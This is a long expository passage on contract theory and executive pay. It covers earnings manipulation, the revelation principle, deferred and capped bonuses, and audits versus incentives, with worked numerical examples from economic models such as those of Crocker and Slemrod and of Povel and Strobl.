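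The manager inflates the report until one more dollar adds as much to her cost as to her bonus:

B′(R) = g′(R − x).

If she reports honestly, R equals x and the right-hand side is zero, so the bonus cannot rise with the report. A company that wants honest reports at every level of profit must therefore offer a flat bonus, which gives her no reason to work. Crocker and Slemrod conclude that no bonus based on reported earnings can induce both full effort and honest reporting.

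In one fully worked example, true profit x lies between 0 and 1. A manager who chooses action a produces expected profit of a/(1 + a), and the action costs her a³/3. Inflating her reported profit to R costs her another ½(R − x)².

| Manager's share of the company | Action (a) | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.379 | 0.230 |
| 0.25 | 0.442 | 0.269 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.290 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.303 |

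When true profit is x, a manager with no shares reports x − 0.97x ln x. The manager reports a true profit of 0.1 as 0.32, 0.5 as 0.84, and 0.9 as 0.99. With this cost function, the slope of the bonus equals the amount of inflation. The bonus is therefore almost flat for very low reports and flattens again near the top. It rises most steeply around a report of 0.72, where an extra dollar of reported profit earns the manager about 36 cents.

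The bonus is flat at the lowest and highest levels of profit because a slope there would reward only falsification. Making the bonus steeper at some level of profit rewards the manager for getting past that level, which motivates her to work only if her work affects the chance of getting past it. At the two ends it doesn't, because profit can't exceed its maximum however hard she works and is above its minimum whatever she does.

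Because a higher true profit always leads to a higher report, the owner can calculate the true profit exactly from the report. But the contract depends on her commitment to pay the promised bonus on the inflated figure. If the manager expected her to pay on the corrected figure instead, the manager would report differently and the correction would no longer be right.

The idea that the best contract involves false reports once seemed to conflict with the revelation principle, a basic tool of contract theory. The principle says that whatever a contract can achieve, some scheme in which the agent truthfully states what she knows can also achieve. Ronald Dye, in 1988, and Lacker and Weinberg argued that the principle did not apply when agents could falsify reports. Crocker and Slemrod trace this conclusion to an assumption that the agent's statement and her earnings report must be the same.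 In their version of the hypothetical scheme, the agent truthfully states the profit, and the scheme then assigns her an inflated earnings report and the corresponding bonus.

The table suggests giving the manager more shares instead. As her stake grows, the company can tie her bonus less closely to reported profit, and she inflates less and works harder. If she owned the whole company, she would need no bonus and have no other owners to deceive. Crocker and Slemrod therefore call equity the better tool, whereas Goldman and Slezak consider stock pay a source of manipulation. They disagree because they make different assumptions about what the shares pay. Crocker and Slemrod assume that the manager receives her share of true profit. They argue that a rational market would value her shares correctly even if she sold them, since investors can also infer true profit from her report. But by Stein's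 argument, a manager who is about to sell still gains by reporting slightly more than investors expect, even if they discount her report correctly on average. Shares therefore encourage work without rewarding manipulation only if she keeps them until true profit is known.

Companies can sometimes recover bonuses after they find that profits were misreported, but when Crocker and Slemrod wrote, they thought this happened so rarely that pay in effect depended on reported profit. The Canadian telecommunications company Nortel promised executives 20% of a bonus target for one profitable quarter, a further 40% for two in a row, and the remaining 40% for four in a row. It paid selected officers more than $50 million after reporting a profit for the first half of 2003. In April 2004 it revised its earnings downwards and dismissed its chief executive. A dozen executives later agreed to return $8.6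 million, and Nortel went to court over another $10.4 million.

### Managers who know their own ability

In Crocker and Slemrod's model, the manager has no private information when she signs, so the owner can set the wage to leave her no expected rent. A candidate for a top job probably does know something about her own productivity. In *Optimal Contracts with Performance Manipulation*, Beyer, Guttman and Marinovic (2014) assume that she knows it exactly and the company doesn't. Effort and manipulation both have quadratic costs, as in the a + m model, and stronger corporate governance makes manipulation more costly. The best contract is convex in reported earnings, so each extra dollar reported adds more to pay than the one before. Pay is also less sensitive to reported earnings than it would be if the manager could not manipulate them.

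An example with two kinds of manager shows where the curvature comes from. Half the candidates are productive, with an effort cost of ½a², and the others have an effort cost of a². Falsification costs either kind 2m², so k = 4. The company designs a linear contract for each kind. If it could tell them apart, it would set b at 0.8 for the productive managers and 0.67 for the others. Because it cannot, a productive manager could earn a rent by taking the contract meant for the less productive kind. This rent grows with the b in that contract, because a productive manager gains more from a higher b than a less productive one does. The company therefore lowers that b to 0.4. It keeps b at 0.8 for the productive managers because there is no more productive kind who might take their contract.

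The company can achieve the same result with a single schedule that pays 0.4 per unit of reported earnings up to 0.75 and 0.8 per unit above that. If neither manager could falsify earnings, screening would still make the schedule convex, with the rate changing at 0.75, but the two rates would be higher, at 0.5 and 1.

Beyer and colleagues also find that when manipulation is harder, the company is worth more, output is higher and the manager manipulates less. In the example, the company's expected profit is 0.25 at k = 4 and 0.31 if falsification is impossible. The temptation to falsify does not reduce real work in every model. In Capponi, Cvitanic and Yolcu's continuous-time model, where the project's value is observed only with noise, the agent both works harder and misreports more than she would if she could do only one of the two.

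The optimal bonus has a different shape in each of these models because its slope serves a different purpose. Lacker and Weinberg's contract spreads risk, so it can be flat over a range of outcomes without discouraging work. Crocker and Slemrod's has to motivate a manager who doesn't yet know how profit will turn out, so its slope is largest where her work is most likely to make a difference and falls to zero at the top. In Beyer and colleagues' model, the most productive manager submits the highest report, and the company has least reason to weaken her incentives, so the slope is largest at the top.

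Accelerating and capped bonuses are each optimal under some reasonable assumptions, even though the first may seem to invite manipulation and the second to guard against it. A board therefore can't use the theory to choose between them unless it knows which problem it faces. There is a stronger case for a smaller slope than the company would choose if accounts were honest, since both Crocker and Slemrod's model and Beyer and colleagues' model produce this result.

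### When a better result earns less

So far the agent has wanted to look better than she is. A badly shaped contract can make her want to look worse. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, give an example that we can read as a contract for a salesperson. He chooses among four levels of effort, and the company sees only his sales. Pay cannot be negative. The contract that maximises the company's expected profit is:

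| Sales | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 |

The agent earns nothing for the best result, sales of 5.2, because that result occurs only if he chooses the fourth level of effort, and the company wants the third. The fourth level costs him 2.2 instead of 2 and raises expected sales by only 0.1. The payments make the third level slightly more attractive to him than the others, and he earns about 2.04 on average.

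Now suppose he can hide or cancel orders at no cost. He chooses the highest effort, which always brings sales of at least 5, and then reduces the total to exactly 5. This earns him 3.93 every time. If he cancels the surplus orders, the company keeps 1.07 instead of the 2.95 it expected when it designed the contract.

Pay that never falls as results improve removes this temptation. Linear contracts meet this condition, and Dütting and colleagues give another reason to use them. If the company knows only the cost and average result of each action, and not how the results vary, a linear contract gives it the highest guaranteed expected profit. When the company does know how the results vary, a linear contract can earn it much less than the best contract would. In a second example, the agent either does nothing and produces 1 or bears a cost of 4/3 and produces 3. Paying 4/3 for the high result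 leaves the company with 5/3, but the best linear contract leaves it with only 1. With n possible actions, the best contract can earn the company up to n times as much as the best linear one.

### Deferring pay

Most manipulation eventually comes to light, so a company can delay pay. If an executive's pay follows each year's report at the same rate, she gains nothing by shifting results from next year into this one, as with the December order. But every executive eventually leaves, and she can gain by shifting results just before she does.

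Suppose the correction is slower, and each falsified dollar lowers the reports of the next three years by a third of a dollar each. Her pay follows the report at a constant rate of 0.6 until she leaves. For most of her career, a falsified dollar earns her 60 cents and later costs her 60 cents. In her third-last year, she gains 20 cents because she leaves before the last of the three corrections. She gains 40 cents the year after that, and the full 60 in her final year. The company could remove the temptation by tying her pay to its results for three years after she retires. But luck would then affect her pay for three years in which she does no work, and a risk-averse executive would want compensation for that risk.

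Marinovic and Varas (2019), in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, work out the best contract for a risk-averse chief executive who can save privately and can raise current performance through effort or through manipulation, which later damages the company. Incentive pay at any date rewards her for working at that date and discourages earlier manipulation, because some of the damage will have appeared by then. It also encourages manipulation at that date.

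The resulting contract defers much of her pay. Early in her tenure, large long-term incentives limit manipulation. They vest at an increasing rate as she approaches retirement, which makes her pay more sensitive to current performance and leaves less future pay at stake. She therefore manipulates most in her last years in office. The company could prevent manipulation with a large enough package after retirement, but Marinovic and Varas find that it prefers to tolerate some, both to avoid the cost of the risk such a package carries and to obtain more effort. It relies more on deferred pay while she is still in the job, when risky pay also motivates her to work.

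The date on which pay vests should also depend on results. The company could fix vesting dates in advance if manipulation were impossible, but when the manager can manipulate results, good results should bring vesting forward and bad results should delay it. This lets the company adjust the manager's long-term incentives without changing her short-term ones. American companies have increasingly attached such performance conditions to share and option awards since the mid-1990s, although simpler time-based vesting remained the norm in the data that Marinovic and Varas cite.

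All of this assumes that the executive knows when she will leave. Laux (2011), in *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*, finds that long vesting periods can encourage short-termism when the board may replace her partway through. If she would forfeit her unvested options on dismissal, a longer vesting period gives her more to lose, so she has a stronger reason to make results look good before the board decides whether to keep her.

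## Why the best contract may leave some manipulation in place

A company may tolerate manipulation because stopping it would cost too much, or because the company is better off with some manipulation than with none. If only the first reason applied, the company would make its accounts impossible to falsify whenever it could do so for free. It would do this in the models of costly falsification, but not in some other models.

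A company that accepts some falsification does so only because a contract that removed every reason to falsify could also remove the reason to work, as Crocker and Slemrod's flat bonus does. Paying bonuses after the manager has left can ease this conflict, and in *Management Changes, Reputation, and “Big Bath”—Earnings Management* it can eliminate the incentive to manipulate.

### What the revelation principle requires

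The revelation principle seems to imply that owners never need a contract that leads to manipulation. If a manager whose true profit is 5 reports 7 and collects the bonus for 7, the owners could instead promise her that bonus for reporting 5. She would then report truthfully, and everyone would end up with the same money. Dye (1988), in *Earnings Management in an Overlapping Generations Model*, called the principle "a nemesis to the study of earnings management".

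*Earnings Management and the Revelation Principle* (Arya, Glover and Sunder, 1998), however, lists three conditions for the principle. The manager must be able to report everything she knows at no cost, the contract must be free to take any form, and the owners must be able to commit to using her reports as promised. Arya and colleagues doubt that any real relationship, even a marriage, meets all three, and they sort explanations of earnings management by which condition each one drops.

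In Demski's *Performance Measure Manipulation* (1998), limits on what the manager can report make smoothed earnings informative. Arya and colleagues illustrate this with a manager who runs a company for two periods. Each period it earns 200 or nothing. The chance of 200 is 0.7 if she works and 0.6 if she doesn't. Working costs her 1 but also teaches her enough about the business to foresee the second period's earnings by the end of the first. She has no way to report that forecast. She could expect 2 from another job.

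If the owners see true earnings, the cheapest way to get the manager to work is to pay her 7.69 when both periods are good, which leaves them 276.23 on average. If she controls the first report, they can instead pay her 3 when the two reports are equal and nothing otherwise. A manager who has worked knows both figures and can report their average twice, but one who hasn't must guess the second figure and is right only 60% of the time. She would expect 1.8 from shirking and 2 from working, so she works, and the owners keep 277, as much as they could get by watching her work.

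Smoothing has no special merit here. A rule that the first report should be 75% of the second would identify a competent manager just as well. If she could submit a forecast, the owners could test her knowledge directly and would have no use for manipulation. Demski concludes that manipulation may or may not be efficient, depending on how earnings behave.

When the manager can make only certain reports, owners can also do better by tolerating lies than by requiring the truth, even if they gain nothing from the lies themselves. Suppose earnings are 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the manager keeps whatever she does not pay out as a dividend. Internal controls let her understate earnings by 1 but never overstate them. If the owners insist on truthful reports, they can never collect anything. She has nothing to pay when earnings are 0, and if the dividend rose with reported earnings, she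 would save money by reporting one less. If they instead demand a dividend of 2 after any report above zero, she reports 0 when earnings are 1, but they collect 2 a third of the time. They would still prefer to see the earnings themselves, so they would accept honest accounts if these were free.

The form of a contract can itself encourage manipulation. Many bonus plans pay nothing below a floor and stop rising at a cap, so a manager outside that range saves earnings for a later year. Lenders' conditions can also lead companies to manage their earnings. When every borrower faces the same condition, a company can signal its good prospects by choosing conservative accounting. If lenders offered a choice of conditions, the company could accept a stricter one instead, without adjusting its accounts.

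**Commitment.** Arya and colleagues model owners who are too quick to dismiss a manager. Working costs a new manager 1 and gives her an even chance of suiting the company. If she shirks, she never suits it. The company earns 10 in each period it employs a manager who suits it, for up to three periods, and nothing from one who doesn't. Dismissal costs the manager 10 for each remaining period, and the owners cannot commit to keeping her or paying severance.

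Owners who see true earnings will replace her after one bad period. That gives her an even chance of losing 20, so they have to promise her 22 for success to get her to take the job and work. The owners expect 7, counting the managers who may follow her.

Now suppose the manager can manipulate the reports, but anything she adds in the first period is subtracted in the second. An unsuitable manager reports 10 and then −10. The owners learn the truth a period late, so she risks losing only 10, and a promise of 12 is enough. They keep unsuitable managers for too long, but their expected payoff is 11. In this example, manipulation helps the owners whenever a dismissed manager loses between 4.67 and 11.33 per period. If she loses less, the saving in pay does not make up for the delay in replacing her.

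Ziv (1998), in *Discussion of “Earnings Management and the Revelation Principle”*, describes manipulation here as a commitment device that can benefit both sides. In this example, though, the owners take the whole gain, and the manager expects only to cover her costs either way. Arya and colleagues admit that severance pay could serve the same purpose, but they leave it out because many employment contracts omit it and because companies actually have to pay it.

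Owners may also benefit from manipulation when they want to impress outsiders. Dye distinguishes an internal demand for earnings management, which arises because manipulation can make it cheaper to get managers to act as shareholders wish, from an external demand, which arises because shareholders want to influence potential investors. He suggests that shareholders might sometimes do better with two earnings announcements, one for setting pay and one for the market.

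Someone else may bear the cost of such manipulation. In another of Arya and colleagues' examples, a safe company earns 150 every period, while a risky one earns 300 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. A risky company that has had one good period and one bad one can report 150 for each and pass for safe. It then borrows at 11.7% instead of 22.2%. The safe company also pays 11.7%, though lenders would charge it only 10% if they could tell the two apart.

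### Manipulation that reveals effort

*Lying to Speak the Truth* (Povel and Strobl, *Journal of Finance*, 2023) shows that the best contract can tolerate manipulation even when all three conditions hold. Arya and colleagues argue that at least one condition must fail for this to happen, but they treat the earnings report as the manager's message to the owners. Povel and Strobl, like Crocker and Slemrod, treat the report and the message as separate, so a manager can tell the board the truth and still alter the accounts.

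Povel and Strobl start from a defence of manipulation that practitioners often give, that a bad report sometimes misrepresents a good company and a manager who corrects it does investors a favour. Jack Welch, who ran General Electric, recalled with pleasure how his division heads offered to find an extra $10 million, $20 million or even $30 million after a $350 million shortfall came to light. But managers of bad companies can manipulate their reports too, so Povel and Strobl look for a contract under which those managers would choose not to.

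The manager can work or shirk. Working costs her c, which only she knows and which is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and a maximum. The company's final cash flow is high with probability λ₁ if she works and λ₀ if she doesn't. Before it arrives, the accounting system produces a good or bad report, which matches the coming cash flow with probability δ. Only the manager sees this first version. At a personal cost g, she can turn a bad report into a good one. If she does, a cash flow that would have been high stays high with probability θ and otherwise becomes low. The board sees the published report and the final cash flow, and can base her pay on both. The manager and the board are risk-neutral, and pay cannot be negative.

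Let λ₁ = 0.6, λ₀ = 0.2, δ = 0.7 and θ = 0.9. Without manipulation, a good report followed by high cash flow has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 if she worked and 0.14 if she didn't, so it is three times as likely if she worked. A bad report followed by high cash flow is also three times as likely if she worked, with probability 0.18 rather than 0.06. Once the board knows the cash flow, the report adds no information about her effort, so by the informativeness principle her pay should not depend on it.

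Suppose now that she corrects a bad report only if she worked. The probability of a good report with high cash flow rises to 0.42 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.582 under effort and stays at 0.14 without it. The ratio becomes

(λ₁/λ₀) × (δ + (1 − δ)θ)/δ = 3 × 0.97/0.7 = 4.16.

High cash flow after a bad report, meanwhile, now proves that she shirked.

To get this behaviour, the board pays a bonus w only if the report is good and the cash flow is high. A manager who sees a bad report must therefore estimate the chance that the cash flow will be high anyway. If she worked, the chance is 0.18/0.46, or 0.391, because the bad report often comes from an accounting error. If she shirked, it is 0.06/0.62, or 0.097, because the report is probably right. After multiplying by 0.9 for the harm that manipulation may do, manipulating the report is worth 0.352w to a manager who worked and 0.087w to one who shirked. Any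 manipulation cost between those two figures deters only the shirker.

The bonus has to depend on the report and cash flow jointly. If the board paid one sum for a good report and another for high cash flow, a shirker would gain at least as much as a hard worker from a better report, so no manipulation cost could separate the two.

Within the range, the board wants g as low as possible, because only managers who worked ever pay it. Suppose it sets g = 0.087w and wants the manager to work whenever her effort costs no more than 1. At a cost of exactly 1 she should be indifferent. Since 46% of hard workers receive a bad first report, this requires

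0.582w − 0.46g − 1 = 0.14w,

which gives w = 2.49 and g = 0.22.

| | No manipulation | Only hard workers manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| Expected pay if she works | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Expected cost of manipulating | 0 | 0.10 |
| Expected pay if she shirks | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The bonus hardly changes, but a shirker collects it less often. The manager's information rent falls by 0.15 whether she works or shirks. The company saves all of this if she shirks but only 0.05 if she works, because manipulating uses up the other 0.10. Povel and Strobl prove that, for any level of effort the board wants to induce, expected pay is lower with selective manipulation. They also show that the board never gains by letting shirkers manipulate, or by having hard workers manipulate only some of the time.

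The company loses some cash flow in exchange. Suppose the cost of effort ranges up to 10 and high cash flow is worth 20 more than low. With a threshold of 1, a tenth of managers work, and the company saves an average of 0.14 in pay and loses 0.04 in cash flow. Because incentives are now cheaper, the company should also use more of them, which raises the best threshold from 1.5 without manipulation to 1.89 with it. Compared with offering no incentives, the best contract earns the company 0.22 more without manipulation and 0.39 more with it.

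### When prevention is better

Large damage to cash flow or very productive effort can overturn the result. In this example, the company does better to prevent manipulation if θ falls below about 0.69, meaning that manipulation ruins more than about 31% of high cash flows. Productivity matters because a board that gains more from effort motivates more managers to work. More managers then manipulate, which reduces cash flow, and fewer shirk, which reduces the company's savings on pay, since it saves most on shirkers. With θ = 0.7, prevention becomes better than selective manipulation once high cash flow is worth about 20.9 more than low. With θ = 0.9, the damage is too small for any productivity the model allows to reverse the result.

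If effort adds very little value, neither contract is worth offering. But at θ = 0.9, when high cash flow exceeds low cash flow by between 9.1 and 12.5, the company would offer incentives only if it could tolerate manipulation.

An outsider who discovered the manipulation would probably take it as bad news, because it shows that the manager worked but also that the original report was bad. At the best threshold, the chance of high cash flow is 47% after a genuine good report and 35% after one that the manager has altered. Povel and Strobl therefore warn that a fall in the share price after such a discovery does not prove that tolerating manipulation was a mistake.

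They suggest that companies already use contracts of this kind. Examples include bonuses for good reported earnings that the company can claw back if cash flow disappoints, and share awards that vest only if accounting targets are met. Between 2000 and 2013, the share of S&P 1500 companies with clawbacks rose from under 1% to over 60%. This is weak support for the theory, since a company that wanted to eliminate manipulation might also adopt a clawback.

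Some changes to the model make little difference. The manager can sign the contract before she learns her cost of effort, because the floor on pay already guarantees that she will accept. If she has to decide whether to manipulate before seeing the first report, a hard worker's expected pay returns to 1.50, but a shirker's is still only 0.36.

Changing what the report reflects matters more. In the main model, the report reflects effort only through cash flow, so an honest report is worthless for setting pay. Povel and Strobl's *Internet Appendix for “Lying to Speak the Truth”* lets the report reflect effort directly and assumes that effort guarantees high cash flow. An honest report is then useful, and selective manipulation lowers expected pay only if the board wants to motivate a small enough share of managers. If the report is right 70% of the time and the chance of high cash flow without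 effort is 20%, the cutoff is 37.5%. Above that, preventing manipulation is cheaper, even though manipulation doesn't reduce cash flow in this version.

### Choosing how hard to make manipulation

Povel and Strobl assume that the board can set g at any level through internal controls or its choice of auditors and committee members. A board that is unsure of the ideal level should make its controls somewhat too strict, because setting g slightly too low does more harm than setting it slightly too high. At the threshold of 1, if g is above 0.087w, the company has to raise the bonus to compensate hard workers, but it remains better off than under prevention until g reaches about 0.25w. If g is just below 0.087w, shirkers manipulate too, the ratio drops back from 4.16 to 3, more cash flow is lost, and the company would have done better to ignore the report.

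The model also assumes that every manager has the same cost of manipulation, g. In the example, correcting a bad report is worth about four times as much to a hard worker as to a shirker. If shirkers could falsify accounts at less than a quarter of the hard workers' cost, any control strict enough to deter shirkers would also deter hard workers. Povel and Strobl consider one milder problem, a free method of manipulation that sometimes fails. They argue that their main result would survive, even though shirkers would use this method and a manipulated report would no longer prove effort.

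The other assumption is that strict controls cost the company no more than lax ones. Povel and Strobl present this as a handicap for their own argument, because more expensive strict controls would be a further reason to tolerate manipulation. This holds in the appendix version, where a contract that prevents manipulation also pays for good reports and needs a higher g. In the main model, however, expensive controls would favor prevention. The company can prevent manipulation without any controls by paying for cash flow alone, since nobody alters a report that doesn't affect her pay, whereas selective manipulation requires controls strong enough to deter shirkers. In the example with θ = 0.9, selective manipulation earns the company 0.17 more than prevention, so if those controls cost more than that, the board should ignore the report and pay for cash flow.

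## Incentive pay and the cost of monitoring

In most of the models so far, the company gets its performance measure for free, and in Povel and Strobl's model the board can also tighten its controls for free. In practice, a company that wants to know how many windscreens each worker fits needs a computer system to count them, and a company that wants reliable accounts has to pay people to check them. The computer system measures effort more accurately, so the workers' pay depends less on luck. Checking the accounts makes manipulation harder or riskier. Whether a company that pays strong incentives should spend more or less on monitoring depends on whether the monitoring improves the measurement of effort or curbs manipulation, and on what the agent can lose.

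### Better measurement makes strong incentives cheaper

The theory began with a linear contract, in which the luck in an agent's pay costs her ½rb²σ², where r is her risk aversion, b is the pay-performance sensitivity and σ² is the variance of the performance measure. A system that reduces the variance to λσ² therefore saves ½r(1 − λ)b²σ². Because the saving grows with the square of b, doubling b makes the same system worth four times as much. A more precise measure also makes each increase in b less costly. Economists call such instruments *complements*, because using more of one makes the other more valuable. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts named this case the *monitoring intensity principle* in their 1992 textbook.

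In *Performance Measurement Technologies and the Trade-off of Risk and Incentives*, Gürtler (2007) works out when a company should buy such a system. If effort a costs ½a², the system raises the joint surplus from ½/(1 + rσ²) to ½/(1 + rλσ²). Suppose r = 1 and the system removes three-quarters of the variance (λ = ¼) at a price of 0.16.

| Variance of luck (σ²) | Value of the system | Does the company buy it? | Best sensitivity (b) |
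|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | No | 0.50 |
| 2.25 | 0.166 | Yes | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.150 | No | 0.20 |

When the variance rises from 1 to 2.25, the company buys the system and sets stronger incentives than before. This may be one reason Prendergast found no reliable tendency for incentives to be weaker where risk is greater. When the variance rises to 4, the system would leave so much noise that it is again not worth its price.

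Gürtler knew of no study that had tested this explanation directly. He points out that 13 of 15 companies using a balanced scorecard, which rates performance on several criteria at once, linked pay to the result, and that rural American hospitals seemed to need better measurement before they could introduce performance pay. Both observations fit the theory, but they also fit the much simpler explanation that nobody can pay for performance without measuring it.

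Controls that make falsification harder can complement strong incentives for the same reason. In the model where a report is the sum of effort and falsification, an executive spends ½b²/k on falsifying, where b is the strength of the incentive and k is the difficulty of falsifying. A control that raises k reduces this waste, and the reduction again grows with the square of b.

### When supervision replaces pay

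Labour economists long held the opposite view, that an employer can either watch workers closely or pay them well. Suppose a company wants a risk-neutral worker to do a fixed amount of work, which costs him c. It catches a shirker with probability q and pays him nothing if it does, but it cannot fine him. As in the earlier example of limited liability, a shirker still has some chance of collecting the wage. That chance is now 1 − q, so the lowest wage that motivates him is

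w = c/q.

With c = 0.1, the wage falls from 0.2 to 0.125 if the company catches 80% of shirkers instead of 50%. Supervision and pay are *substitutes* here, because more of one means the company needs less of the other.

Demougin and Fluet (2001), in *Monitoring versus incentives*, derive general results for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability. The company monitors less and pays stronger incentives if monitoring becomes more expensive or the agent can bear a larger loss. To obtain more effort, it may strengthen incentives, monitor more precisely, or do both. Sometimes the cheapest method is to weaken incentives and monitor much more precisely.

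The two views differ partly because precision plays a different role in each model. In the linear contract, the agent's effort depends on b alone, and a more precise measure only reduces the cost of risk. In the other model, the worker is risk-neutral, and precision itself motivates him because it lowers his chance of getting away with shirking.

The other difference is that the company in the wage example wants a fixed amount of work. *Monitoring and Pay* (Allgulin and Ellingsen, 2002) shows that the conclusion can change if the company chooses the amount. When monitoring becomes cheaper, the company can get the same effort with more monitoring and less pay (the substitution effect). But it typically also becomes worthwhile to ask for more effort, which raises pay (the scale effect).

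To see both effects, suppose effort e costs the worker ½e² and is worth 1 per unit to the company, and detecting with probability q costs the company ½mq². The wage that motivates effort e is now e²/(2q). The company does best by setting q at 1/(2m) and asking for effort equal to q.

| Cost of monitoring (m) | Detection probability (q) | Effort (e) | Wage | Wage minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
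| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

Suppose m falls from 2 to 1. The company then doubles both the effort it asks for, from 0.25 to 0.5, and the wage, from 0.125 to 0.25. If it had kept effort at 0.25, it would have raised detection to 0.31 and cut the wage to about 0.10. The older view is right for jobs where the pace of work is fixed, because the scale effect is absent there.

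The last column shows the worker's information rent, which is largest when monitoring is neither very cheap nor very expensive. *Supervision and Monetary Incentives* (Allgulin 1999) finds this pattern more generally. The company pays the highest wages to workers it can monitor almost perfectly, but they earn no rent because their jobs are correspondingly demanding.

The standard example of a high-wage employer is the Ford Motor Company, which in 1914 introduced a wage of five dollars a day, nearly twice what similar workers could earn elsewhere. Jeremy Bulow and Lawrence Summers had linked high wages to jobs that are hard to supervise. Allgulin argues instead that mechanised and standardised production made shirking easier to detect, so Ford could demand more work and pay for it. Productivity reportedly rose by about half, which fits his explanation but doesn't confirm it, because a higher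 wage would also have motivated workers whom Ford supervised no better than before.

Field evidence is hard to interpret because most studies measure monitoring by the number of supervisors per worker, and a company may employ many supervisors because its workers are hard to monitor. An experiment can avoid this problem by setting the cost of monitoring. In *Monitoring and Pay: An Experiment on Employee Performance under Endogenous Supervision*, behaviour broadly matched the prediction that monitoring and pay rise together. Some workers also repaid generous treatment with extra effort, though not enough for an employer to rely on generosity alone.

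Costly measurement affects the form of pay as well as its strength. Under the informativeness principle, a company should use every free signal that provides new information about effort. Georgiadis and Szentes, in *Optimal Monitoring Design*, assume instead that the company buys signals one at a time. Under certain conditions, it should stop buying once the accumulated evidence crosses either an upper or a lower threshold, and offer a contract with a base wage and a single fixed bonus. Wong (2022), in *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, studies monitoring over the course of a worker's employment. If the employer does not need effort to continue indefinitely, the best scheme begins with a trial period that ends in dismissal after bad news or tenure after good news.

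### Audits as a tax on incentives

An audit is a threat to an executive who has manipulated her performance measure, and the size of the threat depends on her chance of being caught and on what she would then lose. If she hasn't manipulated the measure, an audit doesn't make it any more precise.

Suppose an executive's effort a costs her ½a² and is worth v per unit to the company. She is risk-neutral and receives b times the measure, with no salary, so she chooses a = b and earns b² for her effort. She can also claim a false credit of Δ, which earns her another bΔ. Luck also affects the measure, so the company can't detect a false credit from the figure alone. It audits with probability p, at an expected cost of κp, and an audit always uncovers a false credit. She then forfeits F, which includes the bonus from the false credit.

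She is honest if pF ≥ bΔ. The lowest audit probability that deters her is therefore

p = bΔ/F.

A stronger bonus makes a false claim more profitable, so the company has to audit more often. Its profit is

vb − b² − κbΔ/F,

and the best sensitivity is

b = (v − κΔ/F)/2.

If the agent couldn't falsify her performance measure, the company would set b at v/2, half the value of her effort. It would not go higher because her salary cannot be negative, so the company cannot take back the rent that a higher b gives her.

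The cost of auditing works like a tax on incentives of κΔ/F per unit of b. If v = 1, Δ = 0.5, κ = 0.4 and F = 1, the rate is 0.2. The tax lowers the best b from 0.5 to 0.4, and the company audits a fifth of the time. Its profit falls from 0.25 to 0.16, with 0.08 of the loss due to audits and 0.01 to weaker incentives. The executive's rent also falls, from 0.125 to 0.08. The floor on pay lowers both values of b but doesn't cause the tax. If the salary could be negative, b would still fall, from 1 to 0.8.

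The company could also skip the audits and pay for the false credit. If the false credit does no other harm, this costs bΔ instead of κbΔ/F, so auditing is worthwhile only if the penalty F is larger than the cost of an audit, κ. In the example, a company that tolerates false credit would lower b to 0.25 and earn only 0.06.

### Large fines and rare audits

In an economic analysis of crime published in 1968, Gary Becker started from the idea that potential offenders respond both to the probability of punishment and to its severity. Catching people uses up resources, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to another. A principal can therefore save money by auditing rarely and fining heavily. In the example, a larger fine reduces the tax on incentives:

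| Penalty (F) | Best sensitivity (b) | Audit probability (p) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

With a large enough fine, the company would hardly ever need to audit and could set b as though falsification were impossible. This argument assumes that auditors never accuse an honest executive. If they sometimes did, a risk-averse executive would want extra pay for the risk of a ruinous fine.

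Limited liability is a more basic obstacle, because a company cannot collect a fine of 10 from someone who has earned 0.16. *Monitoring, Moral Hazard and Limited Liability* (Demougin and Fluet, 1995) shows that when a principal can choose how much to monitor, the limit on the agent's liability always binds. If the principal could still take more from an agent who fails, it would do so and spend less on monitoring.

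Suppose the company can punish falsification only by withholding the executive's pay. If she plans to falsify, she also works less, since she may receive nothing. At b = 0.4, deterring her now requires an audit probability of 0.65 instead of 0.20. Those audits would cost 0.26, more than the 0.24 the company earns before paying for them.

A higher b now makes deterrence easier, because the executive has more to lose. The required audit probability falls to 0.59 at b = 0.5. If an audit cost only 0.1, the best b would be about 0.53, slightly higher than if she could not falsify. Audit costs therefore lower the best b only if the penalty doesn't depend on pay. When the penalty is lost pay, strong incentive pay partly replaces auditing, as in the example of the shirking worker.

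Allgulin finds a similar effect in environmental regulation. If the law or a polluter's wealth limits the fine, a regulator can still increase the incentive to comply by charging compliant companies less. For some companies, the best fee is negative, so the regulator pays them to comply.

### Which reports to check

So far the company has audited every report with the same probability. It can usually do better by making that probability depend on the reported performance. In 1979 Robert Townsend introduced a model of *costly state verification*, in which only the borrower sees his income and the lender can pay to verify it. Unlike the executive, who wants to look successful, the borrower wants to look poor.

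The borrower will always choose whichever unverified report requires the smallest payment, so every report that the lender doesn't verify must require the same payment. The best contract is therefore a debt. The borrower makes a fixed repayment unless he reports that he can't, in which case the lender verifies his income and takes all of it.

Suppose the borrower's income is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, verification costs 0.1, and the lender needs 0.3 on average after paying for verification. The repayment is then 0.44, and the lender verifies income 44% of the time. If verification were free, a repayment of 0.37 would be enough.

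Townsend's debt contract is based on the assumption that the lender either always verifies a given report or never does. In 1989 Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png studied contracts that allow random audits. Suppose a borrower owes 0.6 if he earns 1, and everything if he earns 0.2. When he earns 1, he keeps 0.4 if he reports it honestly. If he claims to have earned 0.2, he keeps 0.8, unless an audit catches him and he loses everything. Auditing a random half of the low reports is therefore enough to keep him honest, at half the cost of auditing all of them.

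The principal can also reward an agent whose report passes an audit. This encourages honesty because an audited liar never receives the reward, and it can give an honest agent a reason to want an audit.

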